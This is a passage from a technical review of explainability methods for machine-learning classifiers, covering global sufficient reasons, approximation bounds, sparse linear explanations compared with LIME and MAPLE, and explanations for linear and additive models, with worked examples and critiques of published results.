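Because *v* is monotone, a single deletion pass finds a subset-minimal set at any threshold, as it does for strict explanations. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any network on a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, a program runs the network once on each row, then groups the rows by their values on *S* and counts the decisions in each group. A dataset of 1,000 rows therefore needs 1,000 network runs, however many sets the search tests. The dataset must contain many rows that share values, or one real-valued column can give an average precision of 1.

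Bassan and colleagues contrast this with explaining a single decision, which they prove hard even for a dataset with one row. However, that proof also uses rows that don't match the fixed features, while monotonicity depends on using only matching rows. Suppose the rows are (0,0) and (1,1), and the classifier outputs 1 when exactly one feature is 1. If any row can supply the free values, fixing feature 1 lowers the average precision from 1 to 1/2, because combining the two rows creates inputs such as (0,1). With one row, the global problem is trivial because the empty set always has an average precision of 1.

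### How close to the smallest set

To approximate the smallest global set, Bassan and colleagues start with the empty set and keep adding the feature that raises the average most. The loop as printed in the paper stops one feature too early. They also apply this method to global contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose random variation changes the decision often enough on average. For these, the set it finds is at most on the order of ln *m* times the size of the smallest one, where *m* is the number of rows.

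For sufficient reasons, the factor also includes a term for how much a feature's contribution grows as others are fixed. In the example this term is 4, the ratio of what feature 1 adds at the end (0.125) to what it adds at the start (0.031). The printed formula inverts this ratio. Bassan and colleagues call both factors constant because they depend only on the model and the dataset, so they don't change once these are fixed.

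These bounds are weaker than they appear, because the proofs assume independent features, and the features in a dataset are exactly independent only if every combination of their values occurs. With 20 yes/no features, that requires at least 2²⁰ rows, so the logarithm in the bounds is at least ln 2²⁰, or about 14. Returning all 20 features already gives an explanation at most 20 times the smallest possible size, unless the empty set qualifies.

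The growth term can also be infinite. If the decision depends on whether exactly one of two features is 1, fixing either feature alone adds nothing, but fixing it after the other adds 1/2. The greedy method could then add every irrelevant feature before it finds these two. Without independence, supermodularity can also fail. If *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ and the classifier outputs *x*₁, fixing *x*₂ helps at first but adds nothing once *x*₁ is fixed.

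A global set can reasonably show which features a model mainly uses, but it can be a much worse explanation of a single decision. In the three-variable example, the smallest global set at τ = 0.8 is {3}, with an average precision of 0.813. At the input (1,1,1), its precision is 0.25, so most completions get the opposite decision.

At τ = 1 there is exactly one subset-minimal global set, which contains every feature that ever affects the decision. At lower thresholds there can be exponentially many such sets. For example, a majority vote among 21 features has 352,716 of them at a suitable threshold, all the same size.

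### Explaining typical inputs

In *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) explain individual decisions but guarantee good explanations only for most inputs. As Koriche and colleagues summarise, the method learns a decision tree that imitates the model, then explains an input by the features on its path through the tree. A tree of depth *k* therefore gives explanations with at most *k* features.

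The method can learn the tree in polynomial time if *k* is polynomial in the model's average certificate complexity. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe this as the average size of the smallest sufficient reason over all inputs. An explanation is therefore short compared with this average, but it can be much longer than the smallest one for the input being explained.

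An accurate tree gives precise explanations. Suppose the tree and the model disagree on a share *q* of uniformly random inputs. A random input *x* and a random completion *y* of its explanation follow the same path, so the tree gives both the same answer. The model can give them different answers only if it disagrees with the tree on *x* or *y*, which has probability at most 2*q*. If *q* is 0.1%, the average failure rate is at most 0.2%, and at most 4% of inputs can have an explanation with precision below 0.95.

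Koriche and colleagues give the condition as disagreement on at most a share 1 − τ of inputs, which is too weak. If the tree is wrong on 5.1% of inputs in nearly every leaf and on none in the remaining leaves, total disagreement can be 5%, which meets the condition for τ = 0.95, yet nearly every explanation falls below that threshold.

The bad explanations may also be the ones that matter. The earlier fault detector has 20 switches and reports a fault when exactly one is off. A tree that always answers "no fault" disagrees with it on only 20 of 1,048,576 inputs, and its explanation for every input is empty. The empty explanation works for the "no fault" decisions, but its precision is only about 0.00002 for the 20 faults, which are presumably the decisions an engineer would ask about.

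### Sparse linear rules

The linear explanations of Koriche and colleagues apply to any given input, however unusual. Each yes/no feature has the value +1 or −1, and *f* outputs +1 or −1 for a classifier, or a number in between for a regression model. An explanation is a list of weights *w*, at most *k* of them non-zero, whose weighted sum reproduces the output:

*w*·*x* = *f*(*x*).

In one of their examples, a bank offers a customer a loan at 8% interest. The explanation is that a low debt ratio contributed −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11. A feature set would list the same two conditions without showing that one lowered the rate and the other raised it.

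The quality of the explanation depends on two errors, both averages over random inputs *y* near *x*:

- The **relevance error** is the average of ¼(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*))² over inputs with *w*·*y* = *w*·*x*.
- The **fidelity error** is the average of ¼(*w*·*y* − *f*(*y*))² over all inputs.

For a classifier, the relevance error is the failure rate of the rule. It is hard to optimise because changing the weights also changes which inputs count. The fidelity error has no such condition, so one sample of inputs can serve for every candidate rule. The bound mentioned earlier connects the two errors:

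relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error,

where each feature independently keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)).

On inputs with *w*·*y* = *w*·*x*, the two squared differences are equal because *w*·*x* = *f*(*x*). The fidelity error is therefore at least the relevance error times the probability of drawing such an input. That probability is at least the chance that all *k* listed features keep their values, which is 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ.

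For *k* = 7, the factor is 128 at σ = 0, where inputs are uniform, and about 1.4 at σ = 3. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%, the fidelity error must be below 0.04% at σ = 0 and 3.6% at σ = 3. However, the neighbourhood is smaller at σ = 3, where a typical random input differs from the original in only one feature out of twenty.

### Finding the weights

The integer-programming solver and iterative hard thresholding, both described earlier, search for weights with a low fidelity error on a sample. The solver gives each feature an on/off variable and allows at most *k* to be on. Iterative hard thresholding starts by assigning the whole prediction to a constant term.

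Koriche and colleagues tested both methods on small neural networks for 16 tabular datasets, with ten inputs per dataset, *k* = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples per explanation. Within a two-minute limit, the solver proved its weights optimal for every input with up to 69 yes/no features, but for only two of the 60 inputs with 149 or more. Thresholding took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics card, even with 1,652 features. At these settings, thresholding is guaranteed only to keep its fidelity error within about 516 times the optimum, but its average error was never more than 6% above the solver's.

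The table shows average results for six of the eight classification datasets. The second column gives the solver's fidelity error on new samples multiplied by the theorem's factor, which is 4.8 here.

| Dataset | Upper bound from the theorem | Failure rate, solver | Failure rate, thresholding | Failure rate, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 51% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| COMPAS | 51% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
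| Heart Disease | 78% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Adult | 73% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 13.6% |
| Musk | 61% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Nomao | over 100% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 40.5% |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for these classifiers. A weighted sum of five features is rarely close to +1 or −1 on every nearby input, so the fidelity error stays high even when the rule is precise. The bound is more useful for the regression models, whose fidelity errors were at most 0.024. For a classifier, a user would do better to keep the weights and test the rule directly on a few hundred new inputs that satisfy it.

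Fixing the size also gives up control of the precision. Only one of the eight classification datasets, Credit Approval, had an average precision above 0.95.

LIME's rules also had five non-zero weights, but their sums did not match the network's output on any of the 160 inputs. On seven of the 80 classification inputs, the sum was off by more than 1, which normally puts it closer to the wrong class. LIME often had a lower fidelity error because its rules did not have to match the network's output on the original input. Its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. More data did not help LIME; on the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both new methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

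MAPLE fits a linear model using inputs that a random forest treats as similar, and it does not limit the number of weights. It used an average of 598 weights on the largest dataset and failed to match the network's output on 84% of inputs.

The comparison favours the new methods somewhat, since neither LIME nor MAPLE is designed to achieve a low relevance error. It may also reflect the choice of features more than the weights. Fitted weights rarely cancel exactly, so an input usually has the same weighted sum as the original only if it agrees on every listed feature. The relevance error is then the failure rate of that set of features.

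### Linear models with a flexible threshold

Choosing the features is easy if the model is linear. A linear classifier outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its yes/no features reaches a cut-off. Subercaseaux and colleagues score each feature by the size of its weight, counted as positive if the feature's current value supports the decision and negative if it opposes the decision. They prove that the *k* features with the highest scores are the most precise set of that size when the remaining features are filled in uniformly at random.

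In their example, the weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and the cut-off is 5. The input (1,0,0,1,1) gets the output 1, and the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | 7/8 |
| {1,3,4} | 1 |

Of the ten possible pairs, {1,3} is the most precise, and the next best, {1,4}, has a precision of only 5/8. Since precision never falls along this list, a binary search can find the smallest set that reaches τ. With 500 features, it needs to test only about nine sets.

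Even for linear models, computing precision exactly is #P-hard, so the search estimates it by sampling. If the true precision is very close to τ, the estimate can fall on the wrong side of τ. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore draw the threshold at random between τ − *h* and τ + *h*, which makes it unlikely that the true precision is too close to the threshold. With probability 1 − δ, the result is a smallest set for the drawn threshold, and the running time grows roughly as *d*/(*h*²δ²).

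A user who needs a precision of at least τ can centre the range at τ + *h*. But a small change in the threshold can greatly change the size of the explanation. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and a cut-off of 1,250, with a weight of 1,000 for the first feature and 1 for each of the others. When every feature is 1, a strict explanation must contain 251 features, while the first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999.

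The method runs in polynomial time but is slow. Subercaseaux and colleagues say it requires a lot of computation for 500 features with *h* = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. At these settings, their formula requires about 300 million completions per test, and the proof gives only 97% confidence.

Most of this work goes into making the set exactly the smallest for some threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 320 completions per test are enough to estimate all nine precisions to within 0.1 with the same confidence. Binary search with the original τ then returns a set with a precision of at least τ − 0.1 that is no larger than the smallest set for τ + 0.1. The set may include a feature that adds nothing, but this is a small drawback given that the work falls by a factor of a million.

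Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove that for linear models with independent yes/no features, every locally minimal set is subset-minimal. Repeated deletion passes therefore give the stronger guarantee, apart from sampling error. This result holds even if some features are usually 1 and others usually 0. The ranking by score does not hold in that case, because fixing a feature with a large weight does little if the feature almost always has its current value.

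These results are proved but not tested experimentally, and they cover only linear models. To use them, someone with a neural network would have to replace it with a linear classifier, and the proofs don't bound how much accuracy that would lose.

### Additive and self-explaining networks

Neural additive models are less restrictive. They pass each feature through its own small network and add the outputs, so a feature can have a nonlinear effect but cannot interact with other features. Bassan and colleagues list additive models among the model classes that researchers study for being easier to explain.

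Suppose we want a strict explanation for a model with two classes, which answers yes when the total is at least 0, and the input's total is 3. For each feature, a verifier computes the most that the total can fall if only that feature changes. If the four features can lower it by 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 4, the first three can all vary freely, because together they lower it by at most 2.7. The fourth feature alone is therefore a smallest sufficient reason. Each calculation involves a network with a single input, which is far easier for a verifier than hundreds of pixels that change together.

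Adding interactions between pairs of features removes this advantage. The effect of changing one feature then depends on the others, and finding the worst combination is NP-hard in general, even for binary features. Having more than two classes also makes the problem harder, because each rival class has its own budget, as in FAME's knapsack problem.

An additive model with yes/no features is no harder to explain probabilistically than a linear one, because each feature's small network has only two possible outputs and can be replaced by a single weight and a constant. The ranking by score then applies under uniform completions. With real-valued features, sampling can still estimate the precision of a set, but the ranking is no longer proven to work.

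Bassan and colleagues mention changing the training as another option. For example, training can reward a network for outputting a short feature set with each decision and penalise it when random changes to the other features alter the decision. A single run of the network then produces the feature set, so no search is needed.

We can measure how often this kind of training produces sufficient sets, but it doesn't prove that any particular set is sufficient. If a verifier confirms the sets for 299 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the network's sets are insufficient on inputs from the same source. Checking a particular set still requires a verifier's proof, or 299 random completions without a failure if a precision of 0.99 is enough. Either way, the user checks one set instead of the hundreds that a deletion search would test.
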